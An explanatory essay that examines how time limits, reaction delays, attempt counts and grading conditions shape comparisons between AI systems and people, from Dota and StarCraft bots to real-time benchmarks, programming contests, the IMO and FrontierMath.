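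The result fits OpenAI's explanation, but the comparison between the two delays is informal. Noticing no change in how a system plays is much weaker evidence than measuring its win rate against the same opponents with delays of 80 and 200 milliseconds.

The longer delay didn't settle the argument either. The AI researcher Mike Cook objected that the bots sometimes interrupted an opponent's spell or combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports his objection in its review of contests between people and machines.

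OpenAI Five could respond much faster than a human player even with a human-like delay of 200 milliseconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the system, gives a quarter of a second as the typical human reaction time, but notes that reliable figures for Dota professionals are hard to find. To interrupt a spell, a player must also notice it in a crowded fight, recognise it, decide whether to respond, and aim. If the player is looking at another part of the map, all of this starts late. OpenAI Five received the health and position of every visible unit as data and specified its target directly. Its 200 milliseconds therefore included most of the steps for which a person would need more than that quarter of a second.

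In April 2019, a later version beat OG, the reigning world champions. Alex Irpan, an AI researcher who had followed these contests, thought the reaction times looked more believable in this match (Irpan, 2019, a blog post). The system then won 99.4% of its games over four days of public play, although one human team beat it ten times in a row.

### Is a fair contest possible?

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair:

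- **Input:** whether both sides receive the same information in the same form, such as pixels on a screen.
- **Output:** whether they can take the same actions, with the same speed and precision.
- **Experience:** whether they have practised for the same amount of time.
- **Knowledge:** whether they can use the same compiled advice, such as a book of chess openings.
- **Compute:** whether they have the same computing power.
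- **Psychology:** whether fear and fatigue affect both.
- **Common sense:** whether both know facts from outside the game, such as that dragons tend to be dangerous.

Caps and delays deal with only part of the second item. AlphaStar's agents had each played up to 200 years of StarCraft before the December matches, so no person could have matched their experience. People usually have the advantage in common sense. Someone who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in a new game can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid.

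People also apply these standards unevenly. When two people compete, organisers regulate input and output, for instance by banning some equipment, but treat most other differences as skill. Spectators admire a chess player who calculates further ahead than an opponent, yet may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human", with a human history. They think game results still have value, but that success in a single game can't establish human-level intelligence.

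That conclusion seems right if the goal is complete fairness, but an evaluator may only want to know, for example, whether a system would still win if it couldn't act faster than its opponent. Participants in online discussions of AlphaStar argued that the cap on its actions exists to rule out speed as the explanation for a win, so it only has to be stricter than human limits. Korzekwa similarly considers it reasonable to hold a system to the lowest combat rate at which a professional has won, which was 215 actions per minute in his sample. The number of actions can't explain a win under that cap, but a loss is less informative because the cap may have been too severe.

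DeepMind's own experiment suggests that such a limit was feasible. Agents held to half the standard cap were about as strong as those with the full one. Half the cap is 11 agent actions in five seconds, which the game's counter would show as at most 396 APM, below the 400 to 450 that Korzekwa thought people might reach in combat. The lower cap would not have removed the advantage of perfect aim. One participant instead proposed a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds, arguing that fast and accurate clicking is much less useful to a player who is always reacting to the past.

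Others see no need to remove the speed advantage. Canaan and colleagues cite an argument that because DeepMind wants methods for real-world problems, it is good if an agent finds a strategy that exploits its strengths. They agree that acting fast could be extremely desirable outside games. A former semi-professional player went further, arguing that being good at StarCraft largely means working out the right actions quickly. On this view, people's hands are already fast enough, since MaNa reached 615 actions per minute when he had nothing difficult to decide, and AlphaStar was better at the skill that separates professionals from amateurs.

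This argument has some merit, because fast decisions are part of playing StarCraft well. But switching between two groups with hotkeys is much easier than clicking accurately on dozens of moving units, so MaNa's peak action rate doesn't show that he could physically have carried out AlphaStar's commands.

The game's design is another reason to limit speed. Vinyals and colleagues point out that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. The example players raised most often is AlphaStar's use of Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance. In ordinary play, a large army of Stalkers should lose to a large army of Immortals. With fast enough control of each unit, the Stalkers can win, and a player with that control has much less need to scout the opponent or adapt to what they build.

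## What happens when the task does not wait for a language model?

DeepMind and OpenAI slowed their game-playing agents to make matches fairer, but language models can be too slow for live tasks. They often take several seconds to decide, and by then the situation has changed. A model can fail because it chose a bad action or because it chose a good one too late. To tell these apart, evaluators run the same task with different timing. They can let it continue while the model computes, pause it until the model responds, or advance it according to how much text the model generates.

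Tang and colleagues do all three in Realtime-Bench, the test in which models beat people on web tasks and lost to them at games. It has 30 web tasks and 20 games. In one web task, the player must win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In one game, the player steers a moving snake until it has eaten five apples. The 12 models include ordinary language models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, *streaming models* built for live interaction, and *decision models*, which return a structured choice instead of free text.

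A model receives a screenshot once a second, along with a list of the buttons and fields it can use. It replies with one action, such as clicking or holding down a key for two seconds. If the model is still generating when the next screenshot is due, it misses that screenshot and gets a later one after it has acted.

### Three clocks

On the *wall clock*, the task keeps running while the model responds, including during delays in the provider's service. On the *paused clock*, the task freezes while the model computes and then advances by exactly one second, so the model still observes the game only once per second of play.

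The *token clock* ignores real time. The delay before an action takes effect is

delay = n / (B × f),

where n is the number of tokens the model generates before it commits to the action, including its reasoning, f is the number of screenshots per second, and B is the number of tokens that use up one screenshot interval. With f = 1 and B = 64, the main setting, 64 tokens cost one second. A 32-token reply takes effect after half a second, and 640 tokens of reasoning cost ten seconds on any hardware.

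One of the games is Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, here with a 10-second deadline for each move. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning effort, included the deadline in its reasoning but kept re-checking coordinates. Its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds, so it missed the deadline. On the token clock, the same decision would take 1,501 / 64, or about 23.5 seconds.

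The model generated about 120 tokens a second, nearly twice the rate the token clock assumes. If the provider had served it about a quarter faster, the same move would have arrived just in time. On the token clock, faster chips would make no difference, and the model could meet the deadline only by using 640 tokens or fewer.

### How far the score moves

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both did much better when the task paused for them:

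| Model and effort setting | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so at high effort Claude solved 35 tasks on the paused clock, 15 on the token clock and 7 on the wall clock. The wall-clock figures come from the first of three runs, and Claude's average over all three was 12.7%.

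The paused score is good evidence that Claude could work out what to do in most of these tasks. The wall-clock score shows that it could rarely do so in time, at least on the service that Tang and colleagues used. In Firestone's terms, pausing the task removes an obstacle to performance and shows competence more clearly. But someone choosing a model for live work would learn little from the paused scores, because at high effort Claude and Gemini tied at 70% when paused, while Gemini did clearly better live.

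Claude's token-clock score is about twice its wall-clock score. The difference probably comes from delays that the token clock leaves out, such as sending the request and processing the screenshot. Claude took 5.2 seconds per decision on the wall clock, which is equivalent to 333 tokens on the token clock.

Results on the token clock also suggest that fast service is much of the reason streaming models do fairly well live. Tang and colleagues tested six models on all three clocks, and at high effort GPT-Realtime-2 ranked third on the wall clock but fifth on the token clock. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live dropped from joint fourth to last.

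But speed alone is not enough. The fastest model, a decision model called Jev 1.13, took 0.47 seconds per decision but succeeded only 12% of the time. That percentage appears to count the 20 games as failures, although Jev did not attempt them because it can't process screenshots. On the web tasks alone, its success rate would be 20%.

Paused and live scores are comparable only if both cover the same tasks. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten video games, mostly from the 1990s, such as *Doom II* and *Kirby's Dream Land*. Its "Lite" version used three of the games and paused them while the model computed. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the full test and 1.6% of the Lite version.

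In both versions, the two models reached the first checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*, 4.8% of the way through, and no checkpoint in any other game. Their scores more than tripled with pausing, from 0.48% to 1.6%, only because that version averages the result over three games instead of ten.

The same study has better evidence that pausing helped. GPT-4o reached the Kirby checkpoint only when the game paused, and Zhang and colleagues report that every model played considerably better in the Lite version, even where it reached no checkpoint. Slow responses were only one of the problems. One model used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. In a Zelda game, the models saw that the exit was at the bottom of the screen and kept pressing "down" wherever their character stood. These are old models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would play.

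### When more reasoning does harm

With the clock paused, more reasoning raised the success rate of all six models in Realtime-Bench. When the clock is running, reasoning longer may improve a decision but also delays it. On the token clock, Claude's success rate fell from 44% at low effort to 30% at high effort, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 54% to 34%, but Kimi K3's rose from 24% to 36%.

Tang and colleagues also call the effect on the wall clock mixed, citing GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 16% to 8%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which rose from 6% to 8%. But those figures come from the first run. Over three runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live fell from 13.3% to 10.7%.

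The three-run averages look less mixed. When the task ran in real time, more reasoning mostly hurt or made little difference. Nine models had both a low and a high effort setting. Six scored 2.7 to 7.3 points lower at high effort. The other three, including Astra, scored at most 1.3 points higher, which is two extra successes in 150 attempts.

The harm is easiest to see in Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, who tested agents on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. The simulated time advances while the model generates text. In one scenario, the agent has to message some colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. GPT-5 got better at ordinary multi-step tasks as its effort setting rose, but worse at time-sensitive ones:

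| GPT-5 effort setting | Multi-step tasks | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then repeated the time-sensitive tasks in an "instant" mode, in which generating text took no simulated time. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

So GPT-5's score of zero didn't mean it couldn't follow instructions about time. It still failed about two-thirds of the scenarios in instant mode, but some of those failures may have been due to the harness, which allowed only one action at a time when some scenarios called for several at nearly the same moment. The time-sensitive scenarios also lasted no more than five minutes, and a delay of a few minutes would matter much less in a task that takes all afternoon.

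### Can tokens stand in for seconds?

A test that runs on real time is hard to repeat, because a provider's speed can change from one day to the next. Wen, Ye and colleagues therefore used a token clock in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), as Realtime-Bench later did. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three simple games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. The game advances one step each time the agent has had time to generate a fixed number of tokens, set between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as letting the snake go straight on.

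One agent reasoned at length and planned several moves ahead. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as time pressure increased. The researchers' own design, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. One keeps planning while the other reads the unfinished plan and picks a move before the step ends. AgileThinker's average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Wen and colleagues also checked their token clock against real time. On DeepSeek's own service, running time rose almost linearly with the number of tokens, at 0.047 seconds per token. They repeated the games with one step every six minutes, about the time DeepSeek needs for 8,000 tokens, and AgileThinker again did best in all three games. This is good evidence that token counts can be used in place of seconds when the model and the service stay the same.

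The check also shows how slow these games are. At 0.047 seconds a token, even the tightest setting allows about three minutes per step. A person could easily think through a move in Snake in that time, so the results don't show how the agents would do at a speed that challenges people. In Realtime-Bench, where the game continues at normal speed, generating 4,000 tokens would take more than a minute of play.

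Tokens are less reliable for comparing models, since a token is not the same amount of text or computation in every model. Wen and colleagues warn that such comparisons may be unfair. Their warning also applies to Realtime-Bench, which counts each token as 1/64 of a second for every model.

The choice of 64 tokens a second matters a great deal as well. Tang and colleagues chose it because it is close to practical speeds and leaves room for an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. When they varied the rate at low effort, the ranking changed:

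| Model | 32 tokens a second | 64 | 128 | No time cost (paused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 8% | 22% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4% | 2% | 18% | 22% |

Kimi K3 scores 30 points below Gemini 3.8 Flash at 64 tokens a second but matches it at 128. Gemini's score hardly changes, which suggests that at low effort it usually uses few tokens per decision. Providers' actual speeds range from tens to thousands of tokens a second, so no single rate is the right one to test, and results at several rates are more informative than a score at one.

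### Knowing when to stop thinking

A slow chip is a fact about the deployment, but spending 1,501 tokens on a ten-second move is at least partly a fact about the model. To see how often models misjudged time, Tang and colleagues had an AI judge go through the failed wall-clock attempts and assign each a main cause. It labelled 2,326 failures and put 41% down to problems with timing:

- **Reasoning too long for the time available:** 19% of failures.
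- **Acting when the model should have waited, or waiting when it should have acted:** 13%. In a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, but waited a second and crashed.
- **Missing a change in the situation:** 9%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed two cancelled cruises on a booking site, then didn't notice when one of them reopened for sale.

These shares are rough. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the tested models, and it left another 227 failures unlabeled because the evidence was unclear.

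Training can improve a model's timing. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake. One copy learned in games that waited for it, and another in games that ran on a token clock, which started slow and sped up during training. The second copy also received new observations while it was reasoning, so it could revise its move before acting.

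The researchers then tightened the limit from 400 tokens per step to 50. The copy that had trained in games that wait for the model lost at least 97% of its reward. The copy trained under time pressure lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a kind it hadn't seen. Both started as the same model, and each token delayed them by the same amount, so faster hardware can't explain the gap. Schneider and colleagues also trained a copy to act without any reasoning. The tighter limit hardly affected it, but it earned less reward overall, so a little reasoning seems to have been worth the delay.

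This result comes from a small model in two simple games and may not carry over to large models or web tasks. It still complicates the case for reporting speed separately from ability, because new chips don't change how many tokens a model uses before it acts. A token clock can measure this, and it seems reasonable to count it as part of the model's ability at live tasks.

### People on the same clock

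The people in Realtime-Bench played live, so only the models' wall-clock scores are directly comparable with theirs. On the web tasks, the people succeeded in only 11 of 150 attempts (7.3%), against 52.2% for Astra.

Unfamiliar rules may explain part of the gap, but participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before pressing Start, and the text stayed on the screen afterwards. However, they could not see the interface beforehand, and they may have skimmed the instructions. Letting the same people try each task a second time would show how much of the gap came from unfamiliarity.

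People scored 72.0% in the games and the best agent scored 31.7%, but people saw continuous motion while the models got one screenshot a second. An enemy could turn around between two screenshots, and even a model with no delay would have missed it. The models' low scores are therefore not due to slow thinking alone.

Whether people or Astra do better overall depends on the mix of tasks. Across all 50 tasks, 30 on the web and 20 games, people succeeded 33% of the time and Astra, at high effort, 43%. Astra's overall score implies a success rate of about 28% in the games. If there had been 20 web tasks and 30 games, with the same success rates on each type, people would have scored 46% and Astra 38%. A claim that Astra is superhuman at real-time tasks in general would therefore depend on how many games the researchers happened to include.

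Claude scored 70% on the paused clock, more than twice the 33% that people scored, but people did the tasks without pauses. They would probably have done much better at Snake, and perhaps at the auction too, if the tasks had paused while they thought. A paused score can support a claim that a model is superhuman only if the people it is compared with also had the task paused. The token clock can't be used to compare models with people, because people don't think in tokens.

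## Is a contest fair when both sides get the same time?

In a live task, a slow model can lose even if it chooses well. A contest with a deadline hours away seems fairer, but one side can still do far more work than the other in the same time. Students at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) get four and a half hours a day for three problems, and each student follows one line of thought at a time. An AI company can run its system on the same problems for just as long, but it can make hundreds of attempts in parallel and hand in the best one.

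### How OpenAI scored o3

Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests, gives contestants more points the sooner they submit a correct program. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated 12 past contests to see how its reasoning model o3 would have ranked. People work through the problems one after another, but o3 could attempt all of them at once, which OpenAI considered an innate advantage.

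OpenAI reduced this advantage by ignoring how long o3 took. For each problem o3 solved, it received the median score of the people who had solved that problem in the contest with the same number of failed attempts. If the people who solved a problem on their first try had a median score of 1,400 points, o3 would also get 1,400 points for solving it on its first try, whether it took one minute or ninety.

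The totals gave o3 a rank in each contest, and from these ranks OpenAI estimated a rating of 2,724, at the 99.8th percentile. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, with

chance that A finishes ahead of B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A person rated 3,124 would therefore finish ahead of o3 in about 10 contests out of 11.

OpenAI calculated that if o3's real thinking time on a very large cluster had been used, o3 would have submitted early enough to earn a higher rating than the one OpenAI published. For each problem, o3 generated more than a thousand candidate programs, and a learned scoring function picked up to ten to submit. Generating all the candidates in parallel takes little longer than generating the slowest one.

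The median rule removes most of the reward for speed, but o3 still benefits from its extra attempts. On one hard problem, only 9 of its 1,162 candidate programs were correct. A single attempt would have succeeded less than 1% of the time, and ten random candidates would have included a correct one about 8% of the time. o3's first submission, chosen with the scoring function, was correct, and it received the typical score of people whose first submission was also correct.

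The rule may also be too harsh on easy problems. Nearly everyone solves those, so the median solver is an ordinary contestant, and o3 is given that contestant's speed. The few people who solve the hardest problems are mostly very strong, so there o3 is given a strong contestant's speed. Against the best people in the world, who finish the easy problems in minutes, o3 probably loses points that its real speed would have earned.

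### The same ten hours with more submissions

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, gives no bonus for early answers. In 2024, OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training for the event. The model had the same limits as the students: ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem, chose 50 to submit, and scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 on average.

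OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, and the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. A rule unrelated to time therefore determined whether the same system scored like an average contestant or a gold medallist. The rule hardly affects students, who would have to submit a program every two minutes for ten hours to use all 300 of their submissions.

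OpenAI later ran o3, a better model, on the same problems. o3 scored 396 within the 50-submission limit, choosing from about a thousand attempts per problem, so it did not need the relaxed rule.

At the other extreme, Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, allowed GPT-5.5 only one response per run, with no feedback. They tested it on three IOI problems at medium reasoning effort. Students can submit 50 times and see their results after each submission. On the 2024 problem Message, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 points out of 100 over 81 runs. The much older o1-ioi had scored 80 on that problem when it could submit 10,000 programs. The special training o1-ioi received must explain some of the gap, but the number of attempts surely explains a good deal.

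GPT-5.5 beat the average contestant on one of the three problems and did worse than the average gold medallist on all three. These results come from single attempts, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do with more attempts. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports a full 600 points on the 2026 IOI problems, using a workflow in which models solve, review and verify over several sessions.

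### Three years of the Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO has six problems, each worth seven points. AI companies have tried its problems under quite different conditions:

| System | Time allowed or used | Attempts | Who graded | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Up to three days | AlphaProof kept training on variants of the problems | Two mathematicians | 28 |
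| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | 4.5 hours a day | Number not published | Three former IMO medallists | 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 4.5 hours a day | Several at once, number not published | IMO coordinators | 35 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system (2026) | 4.5 hours a day | 384 per problem in the first round | Official IMO graders | 30 |

The AI systems' working time differed most from the students' in 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), and AlphaProof solved one of its three problems in minutes. AlphaProof's other two solutions took far longer than an exam session. Under the students' time limit, the two systems would probably have scored about 14 points instead of 28. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that people also had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language first.

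By 2025, grading had replaced the time limit as the issue. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's conditions of two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes the company as saying that three former medallists marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind (2025) published a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Gemini's 35 points. Willison noted that Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

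Even that confirmation drew objections. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) describes claims of official grading as "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is different from going through the officials who ran the contest. It calls for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the test conditions. Graders can certify that a proof is correct, but not how the system found it. Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports.

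NVIDIA's entry in 2026 is much better documented. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first wrote 384 proofs for each problem, using three versions of one model and eight prompts. Two of the versions then judged each proof 16 times in all. If no proof got a perfect score from all 16 judgments, the system used the criticisms to revise up to 16 of the best proofs, producing another 192 attempts. It could go through eight such rounds. Finally, the models compared the surviving proofs and chose one to submit.

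The system scored 30 points, one above the cutoff for gold, and generated about 2.31 billion tokens during the contest. A single stream at 50 tokens a second would take almost a year and a half to generate that many. The run also used about 4,800 GPU-hours, an average of more than 500 chips over the nine hours of the exam. The system had the same wall-clock limit as the students, but no student does anything like that amount of work in that time.

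Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the same IMO, where only 7 of the 666 students achieved one. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a set time, and the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. The article doesn't give the time limit or the number of attempts. Deedy Das, an investor, announced perfect scores for four other models, but AI agents based on Claude graded those, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

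### Tao's objection

In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, asked readers to imagine changing the rules for a team of six students. The organisers might give them several days per problem, or let them use textbooks and algebra software. All six might work on each problem together and share partial progress. Their team leader might submit only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every proof themselves, but a team that would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold.

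Tao therefore advised against comparing AI systems with students, or with each other, unless someone other than the competitors controls the test conditions. He also said he would not comment on self-reported results whose method was not disclosed before the contest.

Several of his hypothetical changes match real AI entries. AlphaProof had days to work on each problem, and NVIDIA's system shared criticisms between attempts and submitted its best proof. The quiet withdrawals are harder to check, since a company has no reason to announce that its system did badly on its own unofficial test.

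The same model can score differently under different conditions. In unofficial tests on the 2026 problems, *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compared a new harness with each provider's own coding agent. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in the new harness.

Someone who only needs a correct proof by this afternoon may not care how many attempts it took. Tao's objection applies when a company uses the score to claim that its system reasons better than a student. I think the objection defeats that claim for every entry in the table, including NVIDIA's, though NVIDIA published enough for readers to judge the difference.

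### Twelve problems in five hours

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The contest ranks them by the number of problems they solve and uses time only to break ties. In September 2025, the best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI announced that its system had solved all 12 within the same five hours, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth.

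Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems. It started ten minutes after the students, solved eight in its first 45 minutes, and finished the other two within three hours. Google said this would have placed it second among the 139 teams.

OpenAI placed first by solving 12 problems to the winning human team's 11, and the number solved counts before speed. The result did depend on the deadline, because the human team had one problem left when time ran out and might have matched OpenAI's total with another hour. Gemini stopped at 10 with two hours left, so speed was no longer what limited it. OpenAI used two models, GPT-5 and an experimental one, to generate solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Three students sharing one keyboard can also divide up the problems, but they can't each write a thousand programs in the time allowed.

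### Racing the fastest solvers on Project Euler

A contest fixes the time and compares the scores, but researchers can instead fix the problem and compare how much work each side needs to solve it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) does this with problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. It covers 50 problems and 3,840 attempts by AI systems.

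The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that machines are quick on easy problems but lose their advantage on hard ones, because people are better at ruling out bad approaches. Holmes and Schmitt turned this into a formula:

machine effort = a × (human time)^b.

If b is greater than 1, the machine's effort grows faster than the human's, and people eventually overtake it. If b is less than 1, the machine's relative advantage increases with difficulty. Human time was the average (geometric mean) of the five fastest solving times on the website. Machine effort was the number of tokens in all of a model's attempts at a problem, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes.

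The fitted exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems, meaning that their token use grew less than proportionally with the time the fastest people needed. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, b was 0.644, so when a problem takes those people ten times as long, the model uses about 4.4 times as many tokens. On the fitted curve, it uses roughly 18,000 tokens on a problem that takes them ten minutes and roughly 59,000 on one that takes them an hour. At 50 tokens a second, and ignoring the time its programs take to run, the model would need about 6 minutes for the first and 20 minutes for the second.

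This is evidence against Gowers's suggestion, but only for problems the model can solve fairly reliably. Holmes and Schmitt left out every problem that a model solved in fewer than half its attempts, because otherwise a single lucky success could distort the result. The calculation therefore leaves out very hard problems that people solve and the model doesn't. With a cutoff of 25% or 75%, b was still below 1 for the three strongest models they checked.

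The authors also list several mismatches between the two sides:

- The human clock starts when the website publishes a problem, not when a person opens it. This is why they used only the five fastest solvers, who probably started at once. Those five are also much faster than most strong solvers.
- People can submit guesses until one is right. In the ordinary tests, a model gave one final answer per attempt, without being told whether it was correct.
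- People race to be first, while the models had no reason to hurry. They could run code up to 200 times in an attempt, and may have spent many tokens checking easy answers. That would make the models look inefficient on easy problems and lower b.
- Some of the fastest people may have used AI tools themselves.
- Providers don't all count tokens in the same way.

Another possible explanation is that people spend much of their time writing and debugging programs, which models do very quickly. On problems that need more thought and less code, b might be higher. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these models' token use grows slowly as problems on this website get harder, but not that the models would beat the five fastest people in a timed race.

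### When the limit decides who wins

If one side starts quickly and the other improves for longer, the winner depends on when the contest stops. Suppose a machine's score after t hours is 40t / (t + 1) and a person's is 80t / (t + 14). With unlimited time the machine approaches 40 points and the person 80. The machine gets halfway to its maximum in one hour, and the person in 14. These are invented curves, with M for the machine and P for the person:

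```
score
 65 |                                           P
 60 |
 55 |                                    P
 50 |
 45 |                             P
 40 |                             M      M      M
 35 |                      M
 30 |               M      P
 25 |        M
 20 | M             P
 15 |
 10 |        P
  5 | P
  0 +----------------------------------------------
      1      2      4      8      16     32     64
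                     hours allowed
```

After two hours the machine leads 27 points to 10. After 12 hours both have 37, and after 48 hours the person leads 62 to 39. An evaluator would call the machine superhuman relative to this person after testing only at two hours, but clearly worse after testing only at 48.

In this example, faster hardware hardly changes when the person overtakes the machine. If the machine were ten times as fast, its score would be 40t / (t + 0.1), and the person would overtake it after about 14 hours instead of 12. At the original speed, raising the machine's maximum score from 40 points to 60 would delay that to 38 hours. With a maximum of 80 or more, the person would never catch up. Speed matters much more for a machine whose score is still rising at the deadline.

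NVIDIA's IMO run shows how one side's score changed with time. The system's four complete solutions were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, for 28 points, and the other two submissions within 100 minutes, bringing the total to 30. The score then stayed the same until the deadline of four and a half hours. Moshkov and colleagues let the system continue, and after almost eight and a half hours it found a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave this solution 4 points instead of 1, which would raise the total to 33. Nobody knows how many points the students would have gained with more time, because they had to stop at the deadline.

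### Three comparisons with people

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, plots scores over time for both AI and people. In the test, an AI agent must reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The researchers compared OpenAI's o1 model on three papers with eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They counted the best of three human attempts at each paper.

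o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score then mostly levelled off, even though the researchers let it run for 36 hours. People overtook it after about 24 hours of work. After 48 hours they scored 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

Hours were counted differently for people and for the AI. The people worked part-time over several weeks, so their 48 hours of work took far more than two days, and they could keep thinking about a problem between sessions. Counting the best of three attempts also raised the human score, just as it would raise a machine's. With only three papers, the exact crossing time could easily shift. It was also measured with o1, a model from 2024. A newer model that levels off at a higher score would push the crossing later or remove it, but researchers would have to run one on the same three papers over the same hours to find out.

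Anthropic saw a similar pattern in one of its own hiring tests, which Tristan Hume, an engineer there, described in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). Applicants receive a program for a simulated chip and make it run in as few clock cycles as possible. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since 2024. The time limit was four hours at first and later two. Applicants could use AI tools, so their results do not reflect human skill alone.

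Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants in the same time, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best of them within two hours. In an ordinary session, Opus 4.5 got the program down to 1,790 cycles, about the best two-hour human result. In a harness built to use more computation, it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 in eleven and a half, so the extra nine and a half hours reduced the count by less than 6%. Hume reports that the best people still did considerably better than Claude when they had unlimited time.

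Anthropic therefore could no longer use the two-hour test to distinguish a top applicant's work from the model's, although the best people still did better when given more time. This account comes from Claude's maker and compares thousands of hours of applicants' work with a few runs of the model. Anthropic later reported 1,363 cycles for the same Opus 4.5 after many hours in an improved harness. That result narrows the gap at long time limits, and it means the best people would have needed longer to overtake the model, if they overtook it at all.

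In the third comparison, people had only one time limit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. For *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025), it divided about 40 subject experts and strong mathematics students into eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems.

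The average team solved 19% of the problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% (five problems), and the eight teams together solved 35% (eight problems). So whether o4-mini was superhuman depends on whether the human baseline is the average team or all eight combined. Combining the teams is a kind of parallel sampling for people, but it is generous to them because a problem counts as solved if any team solved it, and no one had to pick out the right answer.

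The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or less than 12 minutes a problem. A team can divide the problems up, but specialists may need hours or days for a single FrontierMath problem. The teams' scores were probably still rising steeply when the contest ended. If so, a longer contest would have favoured them over o4-mini.

Newer models have almost certainly changed the result at the original time limit. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scores about 75% on the hardest tier and Fable 5 scores 13 points higher. The contest used different problems, so these scores can't be compared directly with the teams' 19% and 35%, but a model that solves most of the hardest tier would very likely beat all eight teams combined in four and a half hours.

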